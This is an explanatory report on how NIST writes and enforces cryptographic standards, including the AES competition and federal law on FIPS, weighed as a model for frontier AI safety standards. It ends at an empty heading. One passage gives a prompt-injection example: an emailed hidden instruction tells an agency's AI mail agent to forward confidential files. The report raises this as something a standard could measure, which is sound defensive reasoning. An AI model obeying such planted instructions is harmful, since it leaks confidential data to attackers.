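# NIST's cryptographic standards as a model for frontier AI safety standards

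## What does NIST write itself, and what does it leave to industry?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, and is not a regulator. Its laboratories calibrate instruments, supply reference materials and run public time services. Since the 1970s, when it was still the National Bureau of Standards, it has also written the standards federal agencies use to encrypt and authenticate their data, and much of the private sector has adopted them voluntarily. In artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, it publishes voluntary guidance, tests models when their developers agree, and helps industry write its own standards.

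### Kinds of standard

A technical standard is a written rule, for repeated use, about how to make, measure or describe something, such as the dimensions of a bolt, the test for the strength of a steel beam, or the order of the fields in a data file. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a policy from the White House's Office of Management and Budget for all executive agencies, gives the federal definition. It covers test methods, terminology and management practices as well as product designs, but excludes codes of ethics and professional rules of personal conduct. Under that definition, a procedure for testing an AI model can be a standard, but a company's statement of its AI principles probably cannot.

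Companies, professional societies and others write many standards together in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the engineers' society IEEE. The Office of Management and Budget calls the result a voluntary consensus standard if the process is open to interested parties, keeps any single interest from dominating, follows due process, allows appeals and ends in consensus, which it defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". It contrasts these with government-unique standards, which the government develops for its own use.

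NIST (2016) describes several kinds of cryptographic documents that the agency issues. A Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) specifies basic building blocks, such as a cipher. NIST drafts it, announces it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), takes public comments and sends it to the Secretary of Commerce for approval. Federal agencies then generally have to use it. A Special Publication (SP) doesn't need the Secretary's approval and can appear sooner. NIST uses SPs to explain, for instance, how to apply a cipher to a long message or how to generate random numbers. NIST also issues internal reports, which include workshop proceedings and news of competitions but never specify an algorithm.

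A NIST Special Publication (SP) is guidance, but procurement rules can make it mandatory. They require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, as the legal publisher Mondaq noted in *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The same could happen to the article's subject, SP 800-239, a 2026 draft on AI data centers.

### The default and the exception

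Congress turned the preference for private standards into law with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. Section 12(d) of the Act and the circular from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique ones in their purchasing and regulation, "except where inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical". OMB expects this to save the government the cost of writing standards, let it buy goods more cheaply, draw on companies' expertise, and make trade easier.

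The exception is wide. An agency may judge for itself that a consensus standard is impractical, which includes cases where the standard would meet its needs less effectively. Agencies are also free to act where no consensus standard exists. Before choosing a government-unique standard over a consensus one, an agency should consider other standards that the market already uses widely. If it still chooses the government-unique standard, it must send its reasons to the budget office through NIST.

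Cryptography falls within this exception. A separate statute makes NIST responsible for standards that protect federal information systems, except national security systems, which are used for intelligence, military or classified work. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, the agency develops a FIPS when no acceptable industry standard or solution exists for a government requirement. An older NIST page listed security and interoperability as examples of such requirements. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a government standard before it was an industry one, the reverse of the usual order. The agency published the cipher as FIPS 46 in 1977, and in 1981 it became an American National Standard, X3.92, for a financial industry that was moving to electronic transactions.

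Besides the lack of an industry standard, NIST may have reason to write cryptographic standards itself because the market judges the quality of cryptography badly. A weak cipher scrambles and restores messages as smoothly as a strong one, so customers cannot tell the two apart by using them. A seller therefore has little reason to pay for years of hostile analysis that customers would never see.

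In practice the two kinds of standard overlap. The circular defines a government-unique standard as one that the private sector does not generally use unless required to, and NIST's ciphers fit that definition poorly because companies adopt them voluntarily. NIST's process also resembles that of a consensus body. The nine principles that NIST set for the process in 2016 include openness and balance, which are also in the circular, but not consensus or a right of appeal. Companies can comment, submit designs and object, but NIST states that it makes the final decision about what goes into a standard.

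### The cryptographic ideas

*NIST Releases New Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Process* (2016), a NIST news release reprinted in the Navy's magazine CHIPS, defines cryptography as the technology for storing and sending data in a form that only the intended recipient can read or process. Its basic tool is the cipher, a method that uses a secret value, the key, to turn readable text into unreadable text and back. Julius Caesar's cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet. With the key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN, and a recipient who knows the key moves each letter three places back to recover the message. Modern ciphers work on strings of ones and zeros (bits), typically with keys of 128 or 256 bits.

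An eavesdropper who knows that a message is in Caesar's cipher needs at most 25 guesses to read it. Cryptographers measure that effort in bits of security. A design has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, so Caesar's cipher has fewer than five. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. A machine that made 10^18 guesses a second would try them all in under a tenth of a second, but would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

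Key length only sets an upper limit on a cipher's strength, though. A cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet has about 2^88 possible keys, yet a patient reader can solve a long enough message with pencil and paper by counting which letters occur most often. People discover how far a design falls below its limit through cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, and a new attack can suddenly lower the design's estimated strength.

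A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a NIST standard, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" with a capital, 185f8db3. Anyone who holds the right fingerprint can therefore detect a change to the file, provided that nobody can construct two files with the same one. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts and not 2^256, because any two matching files will do. (In a group of 23 people there is likewise an even chance that some two share a birthday.)

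A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose fingerprint is 4, the signer computes 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by computing 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the fingerprint, 4. A forger who splits 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 decimal digits, which nobody knows how to split with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could split them, and post-quantum cryptography is the search for replacements.

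All of this depends on keys that an attacker cannot guess, and making them requires a random number generator. Computers usually take a short unpredictable value, the seed, and use a fixed calculation to stretch it into as many bits as they need. If a programmer seeds the generator with the time of day in seconds, an attacker who knows the date and the method has only 86,400 keys to try, one for each second of the day. That is about 16 bits of security, even if each key is 256 bits long and looks random to a user.

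The examples so far all assume the attacker knows the method. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers in 1883, argued that a system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a design should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A user can replace a stolen key in a moment, but replacing a compromised design may take years. Publication also lets outsiders attack a design before anyone relies on it. When NIST solicits algorithms, it seeks a precise statement of the security claims, with documented cryptanalysis and, where possible, proofs that breaking the design would be as hard as solving a recognized mathematical problem.

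### NIST's part in AI

NIST's AI work is based mainly in two places, both shown in the slides of a March 2026 update (NIST, 2026). One is the Information Technology Laboratory, where the agency's cryptographers also work. The other is a small center that deals with the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

That center has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In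 the autumn of 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The last change follows the administration's vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It gave the new term the old statutory definition for the time being, so "SI" in a federal document of late 2026 means AI. The order also told the president's science adviser to send him draft legislation for a new definition within 60 days. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that outdoes humans at every task, and Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, warned of confusion between the two meanings.

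Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI is industry's main point of contact in the government. It develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and evaluates models for demonstrable dangers, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure US dominance of international standards. None of these tasks gives it the power to compel a developer.

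CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. An executive order of June 2026 took the same approach. It called for a benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with NIST among the agencies consulted, and for a framework under which developers could offer such models to the government early. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that the framework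 must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

NIST's written guidance on AI includes the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and the data-center draft SP 800-239. Two 2026 drafts from the center cover how to test models. The first, NIST AI 800-2, was released early in the year and covers automated benchmarks for language models. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft advises evaluators to record what they mean to measure and how they will use the result, and cautions that benchmarks suit stable tasks with checkable answers better than subjective or changing ones. The second, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is a draft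 Special Publication released in November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack. The draft belongs to the same series as NIST's cryptographic guidance, so its label would not by itself prevent a later rule from making it binding.

NIST looks to industry to lead on formal AI standards. On 17 February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which concerns AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing software or managing email. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: helping industry lead the development of agent standards while strengthening the US position in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST also has a role in some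 early drafting. One task group of its AI consortium, an association of more than 280 organizations, prepares "zero drafts", early texts of standards that then go to private-sector bodies, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. NIST may write the first draft of such a standard, but a private body decides the final text, whereas the government decides the final text of a FIPS even if outsiders drafted it.

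The consensus-standards policy allows agencies to depart from this arrangement where industry has produced nothing adequate, which may now be the case in some areas. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when the task is booking a flight. Such a gap could be a reason for NIST to write the standard itself, but it could equally mean that nobody yet knows enough to write one.

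NIST could write safety standards for frontier AI itself and choose the methods by open competition, as it has done with ciphers, or it could help companies and other participants work them out by consensus. The cryptographic record suggests that the first approach would produce better standards if NIST's ciphers were good because anyone could try to break the candidates and a public body made the choice, and if AI safety offers something definite enough to attack. Consensus is the better choice if the ciphers succeeded because of the mathematics, or if having a single government author is itself a danger.

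## Whom do federal cryptographic standards bind?

A mandatory FIPS binds federal agencies and the organizations that run computer systems for them, but not the companies that make encryption products. A company may sell a cipher that NIST has never approved, although agencies generally cannot use it to protect their data. A federal car safety standard, by contrast, binds the maker, and nobody may sell a new car that fails it. The FIPS arrangement began as a purchasing rule. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the Brooks Act of 1965 made NIST's predecessor responsible for the government's standards for buying information technology.

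### From draft to legal force

NIST's duties come from 15 U.S.C. 278g-3, *Computer standards program*. NIST must develop standards and guidelines, including minimum security requirements, for information systems that agencies or their contractors use or operate. It must consult other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified US systems. It must also let the public comment, and it must send its standards to the Secretary of Commerce with advice on how far to make them binding. The section bars NIST from requiring specific products or "specific technological solutions", and requires it to allow alternatives that protect equally well. A standard that prescribes one cipher fits this rule a little awkwardly, but it doesn't favor one seller, because competing companies can all build the cipher into their products.

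NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* lists the usual steps. Work starts when a statute or the executive branch orders a standard, or when NIST sees a possible need. NIST announces its plan in the Federal Register and takes comments, typically for 30 to 90 days. It then publishes a draft, takes comments again and revises the text. Once NIST's management approves the result, the Secretary has six months to decide on it under 40 U.S.C. 11331, the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*. NIST's *General Information*, an archived page, adds that the Secretary also receives a document explaining why NIST rejected certain changes.

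The first three post-quantum standards went through this procedure. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) FIPS 203* (2024) records that the agency asked for comments on the drafts on 24 August 2023 and received 103 sets, 78 of them from private academics and technologists. Some commenters found mistakes. The draft of FIPS 203, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, had accidentally changed the order in which the algorithm fills in a table of numbers, and NIST restored the original order. NIST kept the smallest version of the algorithm although a few commenters doubted its security, and it declined to require users to combine the new method with an older one as insurance. The Secretary approved all three standards, and they took effect on 14 August 2024.

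Approval does not by itself make a FIPS mandatory. Section 11331 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to make standards "compulsory and binding" as far as the Secretary thinks necessary to improve the efficiency or security of federal systems. The Secretary has no such discretion over information security standards that set minimum requirements or are otherwise necessary to improve security. These "shall be compulsory and binding".

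NIST's accounts of whether FIPS are mandatory differ slightly. In its 2016 description of the cryptographic process, NIST calls them mandatory by statute, but in its compliance FAQs it says that not all of them are and refers readers to each standard's applicability section. Even for a security standard, that section determines when the duty to use it arises. For example, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 both specify digital signatures, but an agency that needs a signature does not have to use both.

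### The end of waivers

Agencies could once get a waiver from a mandatory FIPS. Under the 1996 version of the statute, the Secretary could waive a standard that would harm an agency's mission, or that would cost the agency a great deal without saving the government as much elsewhere. The Secretary could also delegate this power to agency heads. In 2002 Congress replaced these rules with the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which has no waiver clause.

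The text now in force, which Congress last amended in 2022, has no waiver clause either. The official edition still prints the old clause in the notes under section 11331, where readers could mistake it for current law, and some older FIPS still describe how to apply for a waiver. NIST's *FIPS General Information* states that those procedures no longer apply. An agency may still set stricter rules for its own systems, provided that they include the binding ones.

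The absence of waivers does not guarantee compliance. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, the head of each agency is responsible for meeting the standards, and the agency must have its security program independently evaluated every year. An agency that falls short must plan and document a remedy. The director of the Office of Management and Budget oversees compliance and reports on it to Congress, under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. Courts are seldom involved. OpenJurist's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards* counts only five decisions that apply section 11331, though by the site's own account its coverage of recent years is thin.

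### The President's power over a standard

NIST decides what a standard should contain, but the President can overrule it. Section 11331 of the U.S. Code lets the President disapprove or modify a standard or guideline that the Secretary has prescribed, if he or she finds that doing so is in the public interest. The President cannot delegate this power, for instance to the NSA, and the government must promptly publish notice of the decision in the Federal Register. The Secretary must then rescind or change the standard immediately. A President could order a weaker cipher for federal systems, but cryptographers would know about it, and companies that use NIST's standards by choice could keep the old version.

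On a plain reading, the same section lets the President block a draft less visibly, by telling the Secretary to reject it. The Secretary exercises all of this authority "subject to direction by the President", and the section requires no public notice of such a direction. The Secretary must decide within six months but need not approve the draft.

Other officials have less power over NIST's work. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, but under the U.S. Code these must not conflict with standards issued under section 11331, and nothing in the law on federal information security lets that department direct Commerce in writing those standards. NIST promised in its 2016 process document to act as an impartial technical authority and to guard against "undue or improper influence". But that document is an internal agency report and cannot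 limit a power that Congress gave the President, so NIST's technical independence depends largely on custom and on the embarrassment that overruling a public record would cause.

That protection is probably stronger for ciphers than it would be for AI. A President who insisted on a broken cipher would be contradicting published mathematics. A standard for AI might have to set an acceptable rate of harmful answers, which partly depends on how one weighs harms against benefits. A President could change that rate and claim, with some plausibility, to be serving the public interest.

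### Who falls outside

The statutes exclude national security systems. These include systems used for intelligence, for cryptologic work related to national security, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon, and any system that always operates under the rules for classified information. They also include systems critical to military or intelligence missions, unless those systems do routine administrative work. An ordinary Army payroll system would therefore normally have to follow NIST's standards. Separate rules, in which the NSA has a large part, govern the excluded systems.

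The standards legally bind private companies mainly through contracts. NIST tells companies with government contracts that they must comply with FISMA, and says the same to state agencies that run federal programs such as Medicaid. Read literally, that would cover a firm that sells office chairs to the government. The law's own wording is not perfectly clear either, as it refers to systems used or operated "by a contractor of an agency or other organization on behalf of an agency". The more natural interpretation is that "on behalf of an agency" applies to the contractor too. The law would then cover a payroll service that the chair seller ran for an agency, but not the seller's own accounts.

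Other laws can give companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance without requiring it. Since 2018, Ohio has protected businesses from liability for data breaches if they have suitable security controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework. A company may also adopt a FIPS because its customers ask for it or its engineers trust it.

### A cloud provider with federal data

Suppose a civilian agency pays a cloud company to store benefit recipients' records. The system is a federal information system because the company operates it on the agency's behalf, and it holds nothing classified. The agency's duty to meet NIST's standards therefore extends to the company's servers.

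An executive order of May 2021, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Information Security* (2022), gave agencies 180 days to adopt encryption for data at rest (in storage) and in transit (moving across a network), as far as the law allowed. Civilian agencies that had not finished had to report their progress every 60 days. NIST's standards determine which encryption methods meet this requirement.

The agency passes both duties to the company by contract, usually through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). News From The States describes FedRAMP as the way government agencies now buy software, and NIST gave technical advice on the program. The agency can still choose among commercial products.

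The company must use approved cryptography whenever it protects the agency's data. When a clerk uploads a record, the clerk's computer and the server agree on a key and use it to encrypt the record in transit. The server encrypts the record again before writing it to disk. Each of these operations needs an approved algorithm, in a product that has passed the government's tests. The keys also need an approved source of random numbers. According to NIST, FIPS 203 may be used only with a type of random number generator specified in SP 800-90A. The Secretary never approved SP 800-90A, which is a Special Publication, but it is binding in practice because a FIPS depends on it.

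The company could still encrypt a toy shop's files with ChaCha20, a respected cipher that no FIPS specifies, without breaking these rules. But if it decided that running two systems costs more than running one, the toy shop would also get NIST's cryptography, though no law required it. A rule for federal buyers can therefore change what private customers receive, but only as long as the maker finds a single product cheaper.

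### Could the same law cover AI?

Neither section 278g-3 nor section 11331 mentions artificial intelligence, so their application to AI is a matter of interpretation. Their wording probably allows NIST to write a FIPS for AI systems that agencies use. Such systems run on federal information systems, for which NIST must develop standards, and the Secretary may make a standard binding to improve the "efficiency of operation or security" of federal information systems. For example, an attacker might email an agency a hidden instruction telling the AI agent that reads its mail to forward confidential files. A FIPS could require agencies to measure how often the agent obeys such instructions, and to keep it away from confidential mail if it obeys too often. Such a standard would help prevent unauthorized disclosure of information, which is clearly part of the statutory definition of information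 security.

In 2022 Congress amended section 278g-3 of the U.S. Code to give NIST a duty to write performance standards and guidelines for high-risk biometric identification, including facial recognition. The amendment suggests that Congress thinks the section is a suitable place for rules about systems that learn from data, but a lawyer could also argue that Congress would not have added the duty if the section's general words already covered such systems.

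A President could start the work by executive order, which NIST's procedure allows, without a new statute. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) cites a February 2019 order that directed NIST to develop technical standards and tools for reliable AI. NIST (2019) responded with a plan for federal engagement in AI standards, which lists buying and using products that meet standards among the government's roles. The preference for consensus standards would still apply, so NIST would have to find that industry had produced no acceptable standard for the purpose.

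Some of the most serious concerns about frontier AI would fit the statute less well. Information security means protecting information and systems against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A model that helps an authorized user design a biological weapon may not harm the agency's information or systems in any of these ways. The Secretary could try to rely on "efficiency of operation" instead, but that would stretch the phrase considerably. A FIPS would also not cover classified military and intelligence systems, where a dangerous failure might matter most.

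Under present law, a FIPS could not govern how a private developer trains or releases a model. A company's training computers do not become federal information systems merely because the company later sells the government a subscription. A developer or an ambitious regulator could try to apply the looser reading of "contractor" to the developer, but that reading would also put every government supplier's private computers under NIST's standards. If a model failed a FIPS test, agencies bound by that standard could not use the model where the standard applied, but the developer could still release it to the public, sell it abroad or use it in its own research.

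A FIPS could still influence training by allowing agencies to use only models whose developers had documented certain safety tests, including tests during training. Only developers that wanted federal business would have to comply. The cloud company's reason for running one system may also be weaker for AI developers, because they can adjust the same underlying model for different customers. They already give government evaluators versions with reduced safeguards, and might make a compliant version for agencies while the public used another.

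Binding AI developers would need a different legal basis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy* proposes that NIST build the measures and benchmarks, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require and enforce a risk assessment before a model is deployed. The FTC would act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It could easily bring a case against a developer that falsely claimed to have passed a NIST test, but a case against one that skipped the test and made no claim would be much harder, because the FTC would have to show that the omission was itself unfair. Congress could settle by law whether developers must take the test, and bills before it would give NIST further work on AI standards for agencies.

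Private buyers could also make a NIST document binding on a developer. In American Banker's *How banks should deal with AI's risks, according to NIST*, Jacob Metcalf of the research organization Data & Society noted that the AI Risk Management Framework is not government policy, but that a customer and a vendor can write it into their contract. A bank could then sue a supplier that broke the terms, even though NIST has no power over either of them.

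## How did the open competition for AES work?

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the cipher that replaced DES. NIST chose it in an open international competition that ran from 1997 to 2000 and published it as FIPS 197 in 2001. NIST has since followed much the same procedure for some other standards. The winning design, Rijndael, came from two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) gives the selection team's reasons for choosing it. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) is a retrospective by the official responsible for the work and describes what worried the team.

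### Why DES needed a successor

By the mid-1990s DES was almost twenty years old and its 56-bit key was too short. In 1997 thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days, in a contest set by RSA Laboratories. The next year a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack took 56 hours. NIST had a stopgap in Triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three different keys. With three keys it offers about 112 bits of security, but it is about three times slower than DES. It also encrypts text in 64-bit blocks, as DES does, and that block size was becoming vulnerable to certain attacks.

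The government had meanwhile lost the trust of many cryptographers. In 1993 it had announced SKIPJACK, a secret cipher for a tamper-resistant chip, and a system that let agents with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts examined the cipher and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but they changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery protocol. Vendors also doubted that customers abroad would buy products whose keys the US government could recover. Smid concluded that a cipher the government designed, evaluated and proposed alone would struggle to win acceptance, so openness was as much a way to regain trust as to find a better cipher.

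### The call and the candidates

NIST announced its plan on 2 January 1997 and published draft requirements for comment. On 15 April, 73 people attended a workshop at its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to debate them. The most sensitive issue was key length, since critics had complained about DES's 56-bit key from the start. The workshop favored mandatory key sizes of 128 and 256 bits, and Smid thought it very significant that the choice had come from an open meeting. Participants also discussed requiring 256-bit blocks as well as 128-bit ones, but NIST did not adopt that.

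On 12 September 1997, NIST formally called for block ciphers, which encrypt text one fixed-size block at a time. Every candidate had to handle 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Entrants had to supply a full specification, source code and an analysis of how their design stood up to known attacks. They also had to list any relevant patents they knew of and agree in writing to let everyone use the cipher without royalties if it won. Otherwise, they could design the cipher's internals as they liked.

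NIST had received 21 packages by the deadline of 15 June 1998, six of them incomplete. The other 15 came from large companies such as IBM, Deutsche Telekom and Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, academics, and a small firm in Costa Rica. Nechvatal and colleagues count submitters from twelve countries. Smid's text gives ten, but his table of entrants lists twelve.

When NIST asked at the outset, the NSA did not object to an open process. It also chose not to enter a cipher, which helped NIST, because an NSA win would have made the competition look rigged. A harder problem was that the NSA might privately report a classified weakness in a candidate, and NIST would then have had to drop the design without saying why. According to Smid, the two agencies discussed this and found no good answer. NIST went ahead without a procedure for such a case, which never arose.

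### Why entrants attacked each other

NIST had no money to pay for outside cryptanalysis, but the competition gave cryptographers 15 new ciphers to write papers and dissertations about, and the winner would have the honor of designing a federal standard. For an entrant, a published attack on a rival's cipher counted as research and also removed a competitor. The royalty rule meant that nobody could expect license fees from winning, so entrants competed mostly for reputation, and finding a flaw in a well-known team's work is a good way for a cryptographer to build a reputation.

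The attacks began at once. At the first conference, in Ventura, California, in August 1998, the designers presented their ciphers to about 200 people, some of whom proposed attacks from the floor. By the second conference, in Rome the following March, researchers had claimed attacks on LOKI97, FROG, MAGENTA, DEAL and SAFER+, a third of the field. Some of these ciphers had experienced designers. MAGENTA came from Deutsche Telekom, and Lars Knudsen, who co-designed DEAL, also worked on Serpent, a finalist. All these teams had access to the mathematics of ciphers, yet outsiders found mistakes in their designs within seven months. This is the best evidence in the AES record that open attack itself contributed to the competition's result.

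Attacks on the stronger candidates were more gradual. These ciphers scramble a block by repeating a set of operations, called a round, many times. Rijndael arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square. In each round it replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns (except in the last round) and combines the result with material derived from the key. It uses 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. When cryptanalysts cannot break the full cipher, they attack a version with fewer rounds and then see how many rounds they can add.

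Daemen and Rijmen had themselves published an attack on six rounds of Rijndael that needed about 2^72 operations. Niels Ferguson, a designer of the rival Twofish, and his colleagues reduced this to about 2^44, some 270 million times fewer. That is fewer operations than it takes to search all DES keys, although an attacker would also need the encryptions of about 26 billion specially chosen blocks. They also attacked seven rounds with the two longer keys, but this took at least 2^155 operations. Their attacks on eight rounds, and on seven rounds with a 128-bit key, needed almost every possible block encrypted under the same key, which is infeasible. They also criticized how Rijndael derives its round keys from the main key.

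The team behind MARS, IBM's candidate, objected that RC6, from RSA Laboratories, relied on a single type of operation for its security. The Twofish team tried to break its own cipher, and withdrew an attack it had announced in its original submission after finding that the attack failed.

Competition did not lead people to study every cipher equally, though. The only attacks NIST knew of on versions of Twofish weakened solely by removing rounds came from Twofish's own designers. That may have been a sign of strength, or fewer people may have tried, since several commenters found Twofish complicated to analyze. Nechvatal and colleagues warned that judging ciphers by the number of rounds broken would penalize those that had received the most scrutiny.

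### How NIST chose among five finalists

In August 1999 NIST named MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish as finalists. Attendees at the Rome conference had filled in a form on which candidates should advance. The table shows yes votes minus no votes, beside some of what NIST knew by the end of the second round. The speed groups are NIST's rankings for software, first for encrypting and decrypting and then for preparing a new key.

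| Finalist | Designers | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of security margin | Software speed | Net votes in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 11 of 16 core rounds, without the outer layers | High | Middle, middle | 52 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 15 of 20 | Adequate | Top, middle | 73 |
| Rijndael | Daemen and Rijmen | 7 of 10 (128-bit key), 9 of 14 (256-bit key) | Adequate | Top, top | 76 |
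| Serpent | Anderson, Biham and Knudsen | 9 of 32 | High | Bottom, middle | 45 |
| Twofish | Schneier and five colleagues | 6 of 16 | High | Middle, bottom | 61 |

NIST's first criterion was security. The second was cost, which included speed and memory, and the third was the characteristics of the design, such as flexibility and simplicity. The selection team ended up weighing the last two together. Nobody had broken any of the five finalists, so the team could not rank them directly on security. It looked instead at the security margin, the gap between the number of rounds in a cipher and the number that anyone had managed to attack. Serpent did well by this measure and Rijndael less well. The team refused to turn the margin into a single score, because a round of one cipher is not equivalent to a round of another, and because many of the attacks needed so much data that trying every key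 would have been easier. Nechvatal and colleagues admit that rating the security of an unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

Speed was easier to measure. Researchers tested the finalists on desktop processors, smart cards and custom chips, and Rijndael ranked at or near the top in almost every test. In one smart-card study it needed 66 bytes of working memory, while MARS needed 572. In a study of chips designed for speed it encrypted 1,950 megabits a second, about twice as fast as Serpent and almost ten times as fast as RC6. In another smart-card study RC6 was slightly faster than Rijndael until the programmers added protection against an attacker who measures a card's power consumption. With that protection Rijndael took about 14,000 processor cycles, while its nearest competitor, Twofish, took 37,000.

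Simplicity was the hardest criterion to judge. A simple cipher is easier to analyze, so finding no attacks is stronger evidence that it is secure, but its simplicity also gives attackers an easier start. The entrants also disagreed about which ciphers were simple. Several commenters called MARS complicated, but its designers replied that in one programmer's versions it took fewer lines of code than Rijndael, Serpent or Twofish. One critic thought Rijndael was too simple mathematically. The formula behind its substitution table has only nine terms, far fewer than the formula for a random table would have, and he feared that an attacker might one day write several rounds of the cipher as equations and solve them.

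### Why a vote did not decide

NIST treated the sheets from Rome as unofficial feedback, not as a vote, even though the five candidates with the most support there became the finalists and the top one won. Only 104 people had filled in the sheets, some of them presumably entrants, and nobody had selected these people to represent the agencies and companies that would use the cipher. NIST also rejected a points system because the team found many of the criteria too subjective to score, the public could not agree on the weights, and a formula that the team invented by itself at that stage would have looked unfair.

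NIST considered experts' preferences but did not treat them as votes. At the third conference, in New York in April 2000, the chair of a panel with a member from each finalist team asked which cipher they would favor other than their own. Rijmen, of the Rijndael team, chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, provided that it had at least 18 rounds. NIST selected Rijndael with 10, 12 and 14 rounds. Its team reasoned that adding rounds would invalidate two years of speed measurements, that it was not clear how some of the ciphers would derive the additional round keys, and that commenters disagreed on how many rounds to add and to which designs. If NIST had followed the panel's majority, AES would probably have been a slower cipher with a larger security margin.

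On another question, NIST agreed with the attendees in New York, a large majority of whom had raised their hands for a single winner. Supporters of several winners argued that if one algorithm failed, products would already include another. Vendors replied that customers would require them to implement every winner, which would add cost and patent risk. NIST also chose not to name a backup, partly because nobody could know whether a future attack on Rijndael would also work against the runner-up.

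NIST announced Rijndael as the winner on 2 October 2000 and issued its report the same day. In it, Nechvatal and colleagues write that any of the finalists could have served and that none was "outstandingly superior to the rest". Critics who thought that a cipher meant to last thirty years should put security margin before speed could quote NIST's own ratings, which put three of the losing finalists ahead of Rijndael on margin. The report also set out the objections to Rijndael's mathematical structure, so anyone could return to them later. NIST published the draft standard in February 2001 and took comments for 90 days, which gave critics a formal opportunity to object.

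One of the published reasons was wrong about how real computers behave, and two years of public review had not caught the mistake. The report classed table lookups, on which Rijndael relies, as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". But a processor fetches recently used table entries faster than others, and the entries the cipher uses depend on the key. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete AES key by timing a server's replies. Programmers can prevent this attack with careful code or special processor instructions, so it isn't a break of the cipher itself.

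### How AES has held up

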